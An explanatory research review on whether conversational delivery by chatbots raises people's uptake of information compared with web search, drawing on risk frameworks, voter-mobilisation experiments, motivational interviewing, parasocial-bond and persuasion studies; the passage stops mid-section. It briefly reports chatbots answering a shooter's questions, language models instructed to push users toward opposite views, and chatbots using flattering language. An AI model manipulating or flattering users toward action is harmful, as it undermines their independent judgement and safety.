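# Does a conversation prompt action more than a search that gives the same information?

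## The claim, and what would test it

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language and keeps answering as the person responds. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. A search engine takes a short query and returns a ranked list of pages for the person to choose from and read. Chatbots and search engines often lead people to the same facts. People disagree about whether someone who gets information through conversational delivery is more likely to act on it than someone who finds it by search. Conversational delivery means a back-and-forth exchange in which each reply responds to what the person has just said. Uptake means doing what the information or advice suggests, rather than believing it or intending to do it.

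The question matters most when the information could hurt someone, because chatbot companies have to decide which questions their products should answer.

### The argument from availability

One common view is that it makes no difference to risk whether a person gets information from a chatbot or a search engine. If a search would return the same facts within a minute, the risk is the same whether a chatbot states them or withholds them. On this view, the risk a chatbot adds depends only on counterfactual availability, meaning whether the person could have got the same information elsewhere.

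Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out an influential version of this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined the marginal risk of models that anyone can download as the extent to which those models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search. They used the definition to call for comparison with a baseline, and found that past studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk for most of the seven kinds of misuse they looked at. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says more flatly that a model that merely replicates capabilities "already cheap and accessible elsewhere" adds minimal risk. It also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with those baselines.

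Developers reason in a similar way. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published rules for its model, lists counterfactual impact among eight considerations that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves, and illustrates it with a request for freely available information. The list also includes severity and the vulnerability of the people involved, so availability lowers the weight but doesn't decide the matter alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only catastrophic harms, is stricter and requires a danger to be "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not cause it on the same scale or at the same cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.

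OpenAI has also used the argument to defend itself in public. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's exchanges with the gunman in a fatal shooting at Florida State University. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokeswoman, who replied that the answers were factual and that the information was widely available in public sources. She added that the chatbot "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". Whether it encouraged anyone would not matter if public availability were a sufficient defence.

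The argument assumes that a web page gives the same information, that the person would have looked for the page and found it, and that they would then have been just as likely to act. The second assumption is doubtful when a fact comes up in a chat about something else. People who use the argument rarely defend the third, perhaps because it looks too obvious, but it is an empirical claim about human behaviour and could be false.

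### The rival claim

Those who reject the claim hold that the way information is delivered changes the number of people who act on it. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had tested ChatGPT with dangerous questions, told Euronews (2025) that much of the information was available through ordinary search engines, but that the chatbot turned it into "a bespoke plan for the individual". He also said that people see a chatbot as a trusted companion. In the same report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worried about young users whose attitude he paraphrased as "I'm gonna do whatever it says".

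*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) offers a mechanism. A conversational system observes what someone writes, infers something about them, adapts its next message and receives another response. It can ask questions to learn more. It can also tailor an explanation to the objection the person has just raised, which no web page can do. The paper adds that none of this establishes that repeated use is harmful.

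The mechanism does not have to lead to harm either. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child-safety experts judged chatbot replies to young people in vulnerable situations. In one case, a teenager mentioned failing a test and some turns later asked about the tallest bridges in the city. The experts thought a plain factual answer could leave the teenager worse off, even though it contains nothing prohibited, and they regarded a bare refusal as a missed chance to help. The earlier turns make the factual answer dangerous, but they would also let a better reply offer support. A search engine that sees only the query has less context. So a conversation might raise or lower uptake of a harmful idea, and evidence is needed to tell which.

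### Five things inside a conversation

"Conversation" is too broad to test as a single thing, because switching from a search engine to a chatbot changes at least five things at once. Each needs its own comparison. In the table below, "static text" means the same fixed message for every reader, with no replies.

| Part | What changes | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One composed answer replaces a list of pages | The same facts as a single answer and as search results, with no chance to reply to either |
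| Back-and-forth | Each reply responds to what the person has just said | A live chat and a static text with the same facts |
| Personalisation | The chatbot fits its message to data about one individual | The same chatbot with and without the data |
| Aim to persuade | An instruction or incentive makes the system push towards one choice | The same chatbot with an instruction to persuade and with an instruction only to answer |
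| Extra content | The chat supplies facts, steps or suggestions that the search did not | An unrestricted chatbot and one that can use only a fixed set of facts |

Extra content complicates the comparison. ChatGPT volunteered follow-up information nearly half the time in the tests that Euronews described. If people act more often because they got more information from the chat, that does not refute the availability argument, which applies only when the chat and the search give the same information. Showing that delivery matters requires ruling out the effect of extra content first.

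Keeping the information the same in a conversation and a search is hard. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that researchers usually give the chatbot a paragraph of instructions and that the model makes every later choice in the dialogue. Its replies depend on what each participant writes, so no two people in the chat group receive quite the same treatment. One remedy is to have a second person read the transcript of the first person's chat. This holds the words constant, but the replies answered the first person's doubts and may miss the second's. If the two people then act differently, the cause could be either taking part in the chat or getting replies that fit better.

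Some studies do vary only one thing. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which every participant talked with the same model for five rounds or five minutes about a political belief that was false or lacked support. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to ChatGPT, others that they were talking to a human expert, and others that they were talking to a layperson. Participants became less certain of most of the beliefs, and 29% switched to a more accurate one. The "human expert" label increased the change and the "ChatGPT" label did not, so special trust in the machine seems a poor explanation for the effect. Goel lists better content, personalisation and the interaction itself as the remaining possible explanations, but the experiment could not distinguish among them.

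### What people think, plan and do

Goel's experiment also measured only beliefs. Wardle and her co-authors note that most studies of chatbot persuasion likewise measure short-term changes in attitude, using surveys before and after the chat. An attitude is what a person thinks of something, an intention is what they say they will do, and behaviour is what they do. Someone can come to think well of a vaccine, plan to book an appointment, and never book it.

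Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran measured the second of those gaps in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They collected 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had succeeded in strengthening people's intentions, and then looked at what those people went on to do. They expressed both changes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages of the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary:

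*d* = (average of treated group − average of untreated group) / standard deviation

The effect on behaviour (*d* = 0.36) was roughly half the effect on intentions (*d* = 0.66). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group and scored higher on behaviour than about 64% of them. Both figures would be 50% if the treatment had no effect.

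The loss is probably larger for a study that measures only attitudes, since Webb and Sheeran started from treatments that had already changed people's intentions. We can't estimate the effect on action by scaling down the effect on attitudes, because in chatbot trials the effects on attitudes have not predicted the effects on action. Evidence about uptake has to come from studies that recorded what people did.

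### More willing or better able

A chatbot could increase the number of harmful acts by improving people's capability to do something they already want to do, or by increasing their motivation to do something they already can. The claim about conversation concerns motivation, but nearly all formal methods for assessing AI risk concern capability.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, show this clearly. They define harmful capability uplift as the advantage that "a determined user" gains from a model over open documents, search engines and ordinary software. To measure it they recommend testing people with the usual tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI, and then computing a ratio:

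*U* = performance of people with the AI / performance of people without it

A value of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people without the AI cannot do the task at all, the ratio becomes infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has created a new capability. This design suits its purpose, but everyone in such a trial is assigned the task or a safe stand-in for it, so the trial doesn't measure whether the AI makes people more willing to attempt it. A chatbot that persuaded twice as many people to attempt something dangerous, without making them any more competent, would have an uplift score of exactly 1.

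OpenAI's framework has the same limit. A model reaches its "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful counterfactual assistance, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI handles persuasion risks outside the framework, including through its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. A low score under the framework is therefore no evidence about whether a model motivates people to act.

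A plan with clear steps makes an act easier, and it may also make people more willing to do it because the act feels closer and more real. These two effects are hard to separate in practice. The clearest tests use acts that every participant can already do, such as signing a petition or giving away a small sum, because a change in how many people act then comes mainly from willingness.

### A worked example

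In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to two groups of 1,000. One group gets facts about some act through a search, and the other gets the same facts through a chat. Afterwards, 50 people in the search group and 65 in the chat group perform the act.

The rates of 5% and 6.5% differ by 1.5 percentage points, or about one additional act for every 67 chats. Their ratio is 65/50 = 1.3, which means 30% more acts. Both figures are correct, but they can leave very different impressions. If only 1 person in 100,000 would perform an act after a search, the same ratio would mean three additional acts per million people.

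The difference could also be due to chance, even in this trial. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −0.5 to +3.5 points, which includes zero. The researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest making uplift studies large enough to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. A study designed to detect a fivefold increase could easily miss a 30% rise in willingness, which might still matter across millions of users.

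Even if the trial were large enough and the difference real, the two numbers wouldn't be enough to tell which part of the conversation caused it. The chat group had a composed answer and a partner that replied, and unless the researchers checked the transcripts, it may have had additional facts as well. It would also be unclear whose behaviour changed. The chat might have moved 15 people to act and deterred nobody, or moved 40 and deterred 25 who would have acted after a search. Either way, the total would be 65. The additional 15 could be spread thinly across the group or could all come from a small minority who were already close to acting. That minority matters most when the question is about people who mean harm to themselves or others, and an average over 1,000 ordinary volunteers may be a poor guide to how they behave.

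### Where search ends and chat begins

The example treats search and chat as separate, but they now partly overlap. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) notes that search companies now place AI-written summaries beside the usual results, and cites an estimate that about 60% of Google searches end without a click to another site. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that the current interfaces of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude search the web before they answer.

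Chatbots and search engines still differ. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) explains that a language model can turn one request into several searches and merge the results into a single response, and that users then become less likely to click on the sources or even notice them. But a search page with a summary on top already has the format of a chatbot's answer, without the back-and-forth. Researchers who call an experimental condition "search" therefore have to specify whether it included a summary.

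People also mix the tools. In a study that began in May 2025, Gholami and colleagues tracked the browsing of 308 American Chrome users, most of them recruited through Facebook ads. Among those who used chatbots, only about 8% of browsing sessions included one, and sessions with a chatbot but no search engine were rare. Of the sessions that switched from one tool to the other and never switched back, 60% went from search to chatbot. *The New Shape of Search* (2026), which draws on a different panel, also finds that people tend to start with search and turn to assistants later.

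Many users search first and then bring what they found to a chatbot. For them, the relevant comparison is between stopping at the search results and going on to discuss them. The availability argument uses a different counterfactual, in which a person without a chatbot would have searched instead.

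## Field experiments on talk between people

The comparison between talking and reading is much older than chatbots. *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge*, a history of one famous version of this comparison, starts in the late interwar years with the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues. They held that mass-media campaigns seldom change people's minds by themselves, that face-to-face persuasion works much better, and that media campaigns might succeed if personal appeals backed them up.

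Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet then interviewed voters in an Ohio county repeatedly during the 1940 presidential campaign. In *The People's Choice* (1944), they proposed a "two-step flow" in which ideas often pass from radio and print to "opinion leaders", whose views others listen to, and from them to everyone else. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955). Katz reviewed the follow-up studies in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and judged that they largely confirmed the hypothesis but refined it considerably.

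*The People's Choice* gave several reasons why talk should influence people more than broadcasts or newspapers. A friend can change their argument when they meet resistance, and can show pleasure or annoyance immediately. People trust someone they know more than a broadcaster, and a conversation is harder to skip than a newspaper column. A friend can also get someone to the polls without convincing them of anything.

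This evidence came from surveys. People who talk a lot about politics differ in other ways from people who don't, and someone who remembers a conversation changing their mind may be wrong about the cause. A randomised experiment is needed to separate the effect of a conversation from existing differences between people who have one and people who don't.

### Visits, calls and letters before an election

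Gerber and Green (2000), in *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, reported the experiment that started the modern literature. Shortly before the November 1998 election, they randomly assigned about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to get a doorstep visit, a phone call, one or more mailings, some combination of these, or nothing. The voters didn't know they were in an experiment. The messages were nonpartisan and urged people to vote, and official records showed who did. A visit raised turnout by roughly nine percentage points among the people canvassers spoke to. Each mailing raised turnout by about half a point, and calls from a professional phone bank had no detectable effect.

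Across hundreds of later experiments, the average effect of a visit was smaller. Mann and Haenschen re-analysed 240 American experiments in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*. They separated even-year general elections, when most people have already heard plenty about the vote, from quieter contests such as primaries and local elections.

| Tactic | Effect on turnout in general elections (points) | Effect in quieter elections (points) | Counted per |
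|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstep visit | 3.05 | 4.58 | person reached |
| Call from a volunteer | 2.28 | 3.62 | person reached |
| Call from a paid caller | 0.74 | 1.66 | person reached |
| Letter using social pressure | 1.38 | 2.45 | person on the mailing list |
| Ordinary letter | 0.28 | 0.46 | person on the mailing list |

The last column matters because the figures for visits and live calls leave out people who didn't answer, while the figures for letters include people who threw the letter away unread. On Mann and Haenschen's numbers, canvassers before a general election would have to reach about 45% of the people on their list to bring out as many voters as a social-pressure letter sent to the whole list.

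For chatbots, the effect per conversation is more relevant, because the user has already started talking. The fair comparison is then with the effect per letter read, which must be larger than the effect per letter sent, but researchers can't observe who read a letter. So some of talk's apparent advantage over print comes from getting people's attention, which someone reading search results has already given.

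Phone calls allow a cleaner comparison because recorded and live calls both use a voice over the phone. Kling and Stratmann (2022) found in *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls* that recorded calls before the 2014 midterm elections produced three additional votes per thousand people called. Live callers increase turnout more than recordings do, and volunteers do better than professionals. Nickerson (2006) used eight experiments in *Volunteer Phone Calls Can Increase Turnout* to argue that a brief call increases turnout if it is personal enough. After a later experiment with over 100,000 people, Nickerson (2007) argued in *Quality Is Job One* that the quality of the call, including its pace and interactivity, explains the gap between volunteers and professionals better than pay does.

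One experiment came close to varying only the back-and-forth, though its scripts also differed in length and content. In the week before the November 2004 election, Ha and Karlan (2008), in *Get-Out-the-Vote Phone Calls*, randomly assigned voters in North Carolina and Missouri to a standard script, an interactive script, or an interactive script that also asked them to mobilise their neighbours. The plain interactive script raised turnout more than the standard one, as Ha and Karlan expected, but the version with the request about neighbours was about as weak as the standard script. Interaction may help, but an additional request seems able to cancel the benefit.

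### What "34 times" compares

Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, tested a smaller favour than voting. In their first study, 45 students each asked ten strangers to fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire, some on campus and some by email, with scripts as similar as the two settings allowed. An average of 7.15 out of ten strangers agreed in person, compared with 0.21 out of ten by email. The much-quoted claim that asking in person is 34 times as effective comes from dividing the first number by the second.

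About 186 of 260 people said yes on campus, compared with about 4 of 190 by email. If four more people had agreed by email, the ratio between the two rates would have halved. Unopened emails also counted as refusals, so the email result depends on both how many people noticed the request and how many were persuaded by it.

The second study partly separated them. Requesters asked only people who had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for $1, and the new favour was to correct the grammar in a document for no pay. On average, 5.43 out of seven people (78%) agreed in person, compared with 2.43 (35%) by email, so the ratio fell from 34 to a little over two. Even this estimate is shaky, because only 44 of the 210 people who got the email completed the paid questionnaire, and the researchers built their email groups of seven by drawing repeatedly from those 44. A technician had also sent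 the emails in one batch from a made-up university address, to satisfy the university's ethics board.

People felt more trust and empathy toward requesters they met in person than toward those who emailed. Roghanizad and Bohns used these ratings to explain why requesters overestimated how effective their emails would be. Their analysis doesn't show that trust caused the difference in compliance, although that is a reasonable guess.

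Neither study really tested dialogue, because the people on campus were following a script. The main difference was that another person was physically present. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's summary of the pair's 2022 follow-up, asking in person worked better than every other channel, and channels carrying more than text worked better than email. A text chatbot has no face or tone of voice, so it is closer to email, though it has one advantage over an email from a stranger because the user sought it out.

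### Mobilising and converting

Turnout experiments ask people to do something that most of them already approve of. Campaigns are much less successful when they try to change whom people vote for. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones, most of them run in 2016 with an experienced canvassing organisation. The canvassers in the new experiments asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then made a case on that issue, so the conversations were partly tailored to the individual.

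Within two months of a general election, personal contact moved vote choice by an estimated 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). The estimate for mail, advertisements and other impersonal contact was 0.28 points. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero, and talk had no clear advantage over impersonal contact in changing votes. Kalla and Broockman also pooled both kinds of contact in the earlier studies, and their best guess was that campaigns persuade about one voter in 800.

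Poor canvassing can't explain this, because the same organisation raised turnout by nearly two points in North Carolina in 2016, more than past experiments would predict. It raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor. Contact also had an average effect of 3.23 points in referendums.

These results are consistent if the two kinds of voter face different obstacles. A supporter who hasn't voted has to overcome forgetfulness or inertia, and a visit can help with that. A voter who prefers the other party has to give up a preference that a party label and months of news coverage have usually reinforced. In a primary, every candidate has the same party label, so opinions are weaker and a conversation can still change them. Persuasion sometimes works early in a general election campaign too, but the effect fades. In a 2015 special election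 in Washington state, a six-point gain had mostly disappeared by the post-election survey.

Kalla and Broockman also tested whether arguing for a candidate brought that candidate's existing supporters to the polls. They found no clear sign that it did, though the test had little statistical power. Still, a speaker who wants someone to act probably has to ask for the act itself, since praising a candidate to someone who already agrees may not be enough.

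If the same pattern holds for harmful information, a few minutes of talk will rarely persuade someone who has no wish to act on it, just as it rarely converts a committed partisan. Someone who already half wants to act is more like a supporter who hasn't got round to voting. The analogy is loose, because voting is legal, easy and socially approved, and most harmful acts are none of these.

### The same visit with and without stories

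The most informative experiment in this literature compared two kinds of conversation. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, studied visits that aimed to reduce hostility to unauthorised immigrants in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections. Canvassers reached 2,374 people at their doors, each already randomly assigned to one of three conversations.

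In the full version, canvassers asked for the person's opinion and listened without judging it. They talked about immigrants they knew, or about their own lives if they were immigrants, and asked the person to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion. They also corrected common misconceptions and made arguments. The short version kept the opening question, the corrections and the arguments but left out the stories. A third group had a one-minute chat about something else.

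The short version had almost no effect on attitudes (*d* = 0.02). The full version improved them by *d* = 0.08, and the effect was still there about four and a half months later. This is a small effect, which left the average person in the full group more favourable than about 53% of the comparison group. The average share of individual policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The surveys recorded only opinions, so the experiment gives no evidence about uptake.

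Both versions involved a live person who listened and replied, but only one worked, so back-and-forth was not enough on its own. It's harder to say what the stories contributed. The full conversations averaged 11 minutes and the short ones five, so the extra time could also explain the difference. Kalla and Broockman chose not to pad the short version because any filler would have introduced another difference.

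Their second experiment, on attitudes to transgender people, suggests that exchanging stories may matter less than hearing one. Some canvassers showed voters a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilets. They discussed it with the voter but were not supposed to tell or ask for personal stories. Others showed the video and exchanged stories as well. Both versions had an effect of *d* = 0.08, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a real difference. A canvasser was also on the doorstep in both cases, so this isn't a comparison between a conversation and a video watched alone.

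In a third experiment, canvassers exchanged stories by phone. The effect appears half as large (*d* = 0.04), but many people hung up early. Among those who stayed long enough to give their first opinion, the estimate was 0.08 by phone, against 0.10 for the doorstep visits in the second experiment. If that adjustment is right, the effect is only slightly weaker without face-to-face contact once a conversation is under way. That would be encouraging for chatbot designers but worrying for anyone who relies on physical presence as a safeguard.

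Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, later separated three strategies that the earlier visits had combined. Their evidence favours "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experience of someone in the other group. People can also read that kind of story in a text. A chatbot has no experience of its own to report, but it could pass on a stranger's, as the canvassers with the video did.

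### Getting people to argue for change themselves

In some conversations, the person who might change makes most of the arguments for changing. The best-known method of this kind is motivational interviewing, which the psychologist William Miller developed in the 1980s for problem drinkers and later refined with Stephen Rollnick. The counsellor asks open questions, repeats back what the client seems to mean, and draws out "change talk", the client's own reasons for changing. Counsellors often ask clients to rate how important it is to cut down, from 0 to 10. If a client answers 4, the counsellor asks why it isn't 2, and the client has to give reasons for cutting down.

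*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Brad Lundahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 119 studies, many of them on drinking, smoking and drug use. Motivational interviewing had an average effect of *g* = 0.28 against weak comparisons, such as a waiting list or a leaflet (*g* is *d* corrected for small samples). Its average effect against other specific treatments was 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

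A skilled conversation therefore works slightly better than a leaflet or nothing, including on measures of what people did. The comparison with other treatments gives little reason to credit the special technique. An hour with an attentive person may account for most of the effect, whatever method that person follows. Most clients in these trials also had some reason to want to change, so the task was closer to mobilising people than to converting them. The method depends more on words than on presence, and researchers have since built a chatbot that conducts such interviews.

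### What a text chatbot could copy

Answering objections doesn't always change people's minds, though it seems to be the obvious advantage of talk over print. A chatbot can answer objections in text, with more facts than a volunteer with a script and without running out of patience. The short visits about immigration also dealt with people's misconceptions, but they changed almost nothing. Kalla and Broockman attribute this kind of failure partly to self-image, since giving way means admitting an error, and partly to reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is pushing or manipulating them. Goel's participants, who discussed false or unsupported beliefs, did change their views. An objection that rests on a factual mistake is probably easier to remove than one that protects a person's sense of who they are.

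Social pressure depends more on other people, though it doesn't require a conversation. Mann and Haenschen found that letters using it were about five times as effective as ordinary ones. In the best-known example, *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Christopher Larimer mailed Michigan households a form letter listing who on their street had voted. It said that they and their neighbours would get an updated list after the election. Turnout rose by about eight percentage points, almost as much as after a doorstep visit in New Haven.

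A chatbot can describe what other people do or approve of, but it usually can't make users feel watched by someone whose opinion matters to them, and they can refuse it by closing a window. A private chat with a machine therefore removes the social pressure to comply. But much of the social pressure in human conversation restrains people, and removing that too may make a harmful act more likely. A friend who hears about a plan to hurt someone, for example, will normally object and may tell somebody else.

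There is little evidence from elections on whether saying "I'll do it" aloud binds the speaker, as people often assume. *When Does Increasing Mobilization Effort Increase Turnout?* describes an experiment in which callers rang people a second time before an election to remind them to vote. The reminder raised turnout by 1.2 percentage points among people reached earlier, but the experiment found no difference in its effect between those who had said they would vote and those who had not. If saying so had created an obligation, the reminder might have worked better on the people who had said it. This is weak evidence, since people chose their own answers and those who promised to vote may have been likely to vote anyway.

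David Nickerson and Todd Rogers (2010) provide a better test in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, which reports an experiment with 287,228 people during the 2008 presidential election. One group of callers encouraged people to vote. A second group also asked whether they intended to. Neither script had a significant effect. A third group went on to ask what time the person would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. This raised turnout by 4.1 points among the people reached. The entire gain came from households with a single eligible voter, where it was 9.1 points, perhaps because people who live with other voters make such plans together anyway. A chatbot can also ask whether someone intends to act and bring up the answer a week later, but it is doubtful that people would feel they had made a promise by typing it to a machine.

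The third script used what psychologists call implementation intentions. These are plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y", made in advance so that the person doesn't have to decide again when X arises. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests and found that forming such plans helped people achieve their goals, with an effect size of *d* = 0.65. An update by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer, *The When and How of Planning*, covered 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The plans worked better for people who were already strongly motivated. They mostly help people act on intentions they already have, and do little for someone who has no such intention.

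Prompting people to plan when they will act is the mechanism that least requires a human being. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, tested it with letters to the employees of a large firm. Every letter listed the times and places of free flu-shot clinics, and some also had a space to write down a plan. Among employees whose letters had no such space, 33.1% got the shot. A space for the date alone raised that by a statistically insignificant 1.5 percentage points, and a space for both date and time raised it by 4.2. Unlike a letter, a chatbot can check whether the user has filled in a time and ask again if the plan is vague.

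## Bonds with media figures and chatbots

Lazarsfeld and his colleagues thought that people trust a friend more than a broadcaster. But some television viewers came to feel that the broadcaster was a friend. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described this feeling in a 1956 essay, quoted in Reagle's *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*. They wrote that radio, television and films "give the illusion of face-to-face relationship with the performer". A presenter greets the audience, looks into the camera and pauses as if for an answer. Viewers may respond as they would to a guest, although the presenter doesn't know them.

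Researchers now distinguish parasocial interaction, the sense of contact while a programme is on, from a parasocial relationship, a lasting bond that a person feels with a media figure who does not know them. People don't feel close to a page of search results, so if closeness makes people follow suggestions, they could be more likely to act on a chatbot's answer even when it adds no information to what a search would have found.

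### Bonds and persuasion

People who feel bonds with media figures tend to be more persuaded. *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020) pooled 120 studies from four decades and found that parasocial relationships correlated strongly with persuasive outcomes. The correlation did not differ for parasocial interactions, so a brief feeling of contact may matter as much as a long attachment. The meta-analysis found no significant link between parasocial relationships and social deficiencies, which counts against the idea that only isolated people form them.

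A correlation can't show that the bond caused the persuasion. Tukachinsky and colleagues also found that bonds correlate with homophily, or similarity between the person and the figure. Someone who already wants to run a marathon is more likely to follow a runner online, feel close to that runner and buy the shoes the runner recommends. That person might have bought similar shoes without any bond.

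Most of the evidence has this weakness. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (Schramm, Liebers and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost two thirds of the studies from 1956 to 2015 were surveys with no experimental design, and fewer than one in five were experiments. Of the 281 studies it collected from 2016 to 2020, 59.1% were surveys and 24.6% were experiments. The most popular questionnaire, which 86 of those studies used, doesn't properly separate parasocial interactions from parasocial relationships.

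More experiments would help only up to a point, because researchers can randomly assign people to watch a video in which an influencer looks into the camera, but not to follow that influencer for three years.

### Is the bond with a chatbot one-sided?

In *Ghosting the Machine*, Banks (2026) objects to using the word "parasocial" for chatbots. Horton and Wohl described a parasocial encounter as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". Banks argues that no part of this description fits a chat, because each reply depends on what the user has just written, the user steers the exchange as much as the machine does, and many systems adapt to the user over time. Banks defines reciprocity as an exchange in which each side's actions depend on the other's. This definition doesn't require intentions or feelings, and a chatbot meets it easily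 because it has to answer.

One objection is that the relationship is lopsided, because a chatbot can't choose to stay out of it. Banks answers that children can't easily leave their parents either. A critic could also say that the user is responding to a fiction, a commercial product that presents itself as a friend. Banks partly accepts this, but points to research in which users who were intimate with a chatbot knew that it was a machine and took that into account. A critic might also object that users project feelings onto something that can't return them. Banks replies that people do much the same with their dogs, and that nobody calls that parasocial. Spiegel, a philosopher, takes a middle position and still applies the term "parasocial" to newer forms of engagement, but treats their reciprocity as the main difference from the traditional kind.

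Banks seems right about how the exchange is structured, whatever the best word for it is. The difference also matters for whether people take up advice, because a fan who doubts a singer's diet can't question the singer, whereas a chatbot user can raise each doubt and get an answer. Research on media figures might therefore underestimate a chatbot's influence. But it might also overestimate it, since a celebrity has fame, a public record and a crowd of other fans that a chatbot lacks.

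### Computers as social actors

Researchers have also studied whether people treat machines as people without forming a lasting bond. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people respond socially to computers and other media, much as they do to other people. This became known as the "computers are social actors" thesis. Nass and Youngme Moon added in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) that the response is mindless. A few cues, such as words on a screen and turn-taking, trigger a social habit, which people follow even though they would deny that a computer deserves such treatment.

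In one well-known experiment, participants worked with a desktop computer and then rated its performance. They rated it more kindly when they answered on that same computer than on another computer or on paper, as if to spare its feelings. *Talking body* summarises other experiments in which people viewed a computer more positively if it was labelled a teammate and preferred computers that flattered them.

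Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment as closely as possible and found no sign of the effect. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology while it is new and stop as they get used to it. If chatbots trigger the same social habits, knowing that a chatbot is a program may not protect users much.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites the failed replication but still expects the thesis to apply to chatbots, because they are fairly new and give far richer social cues than a 1990s desktop. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes an alternative view, that people who spend a lot of time with machines gradually learn separate habits for dealing with them. The thesis rests on many experiments, so one failed replication doesn't settle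 the matter. However, being polite to a computer is very different from doing what it suggests.

### Told it was a machine

In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which people did not treat chatbots exactly as they treat people. It made a difference whether participants thought they were talking to a chatbot or a person. In the experiments, which Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both groups, a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to move the participant towards the opposite of their initial view.

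People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Pilot studies suggest that they saw little point in arguing with something that would not change its mind. Participants in those studies rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded.

People who raised fewer objections changed their opinions more, which is surprising because the usual theory is that a chatbot persuades people by answering their objections. The result may not extend to a chatbot that only answers questions, because this one was meant to persuade. It also may not extend to action, because changing an opinion is different from acting on it, and most people can change their minds on these topics without giving anything up.

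Other experiments with labels had mixed results. Goel's participants changed their beliefs more when they thought they were talking to a human expert, but the "ChatGPT" label did not have this effect. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised that it was an AI. Both concerned factual claims, where good evidence may matter more than who presents it. When to exercise is closer to a matter of taste, so the outcome may depend more on whether people bother to defend their preference.

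Requests for money may work differently. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Weiyan Shi and colleagues in which chatbots that people perceived as human drew more donations. But perceptions aren't randomly assigned, and generous people may be more likely to believe they are talking to a person.

### Warmth and personality

Many chatbots have a friendly manner, which designers can change without changing the facts. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested a friendly manner on 199 people, who each answered six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. One group saw neutral answers, while the other saw the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional words, opening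 with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

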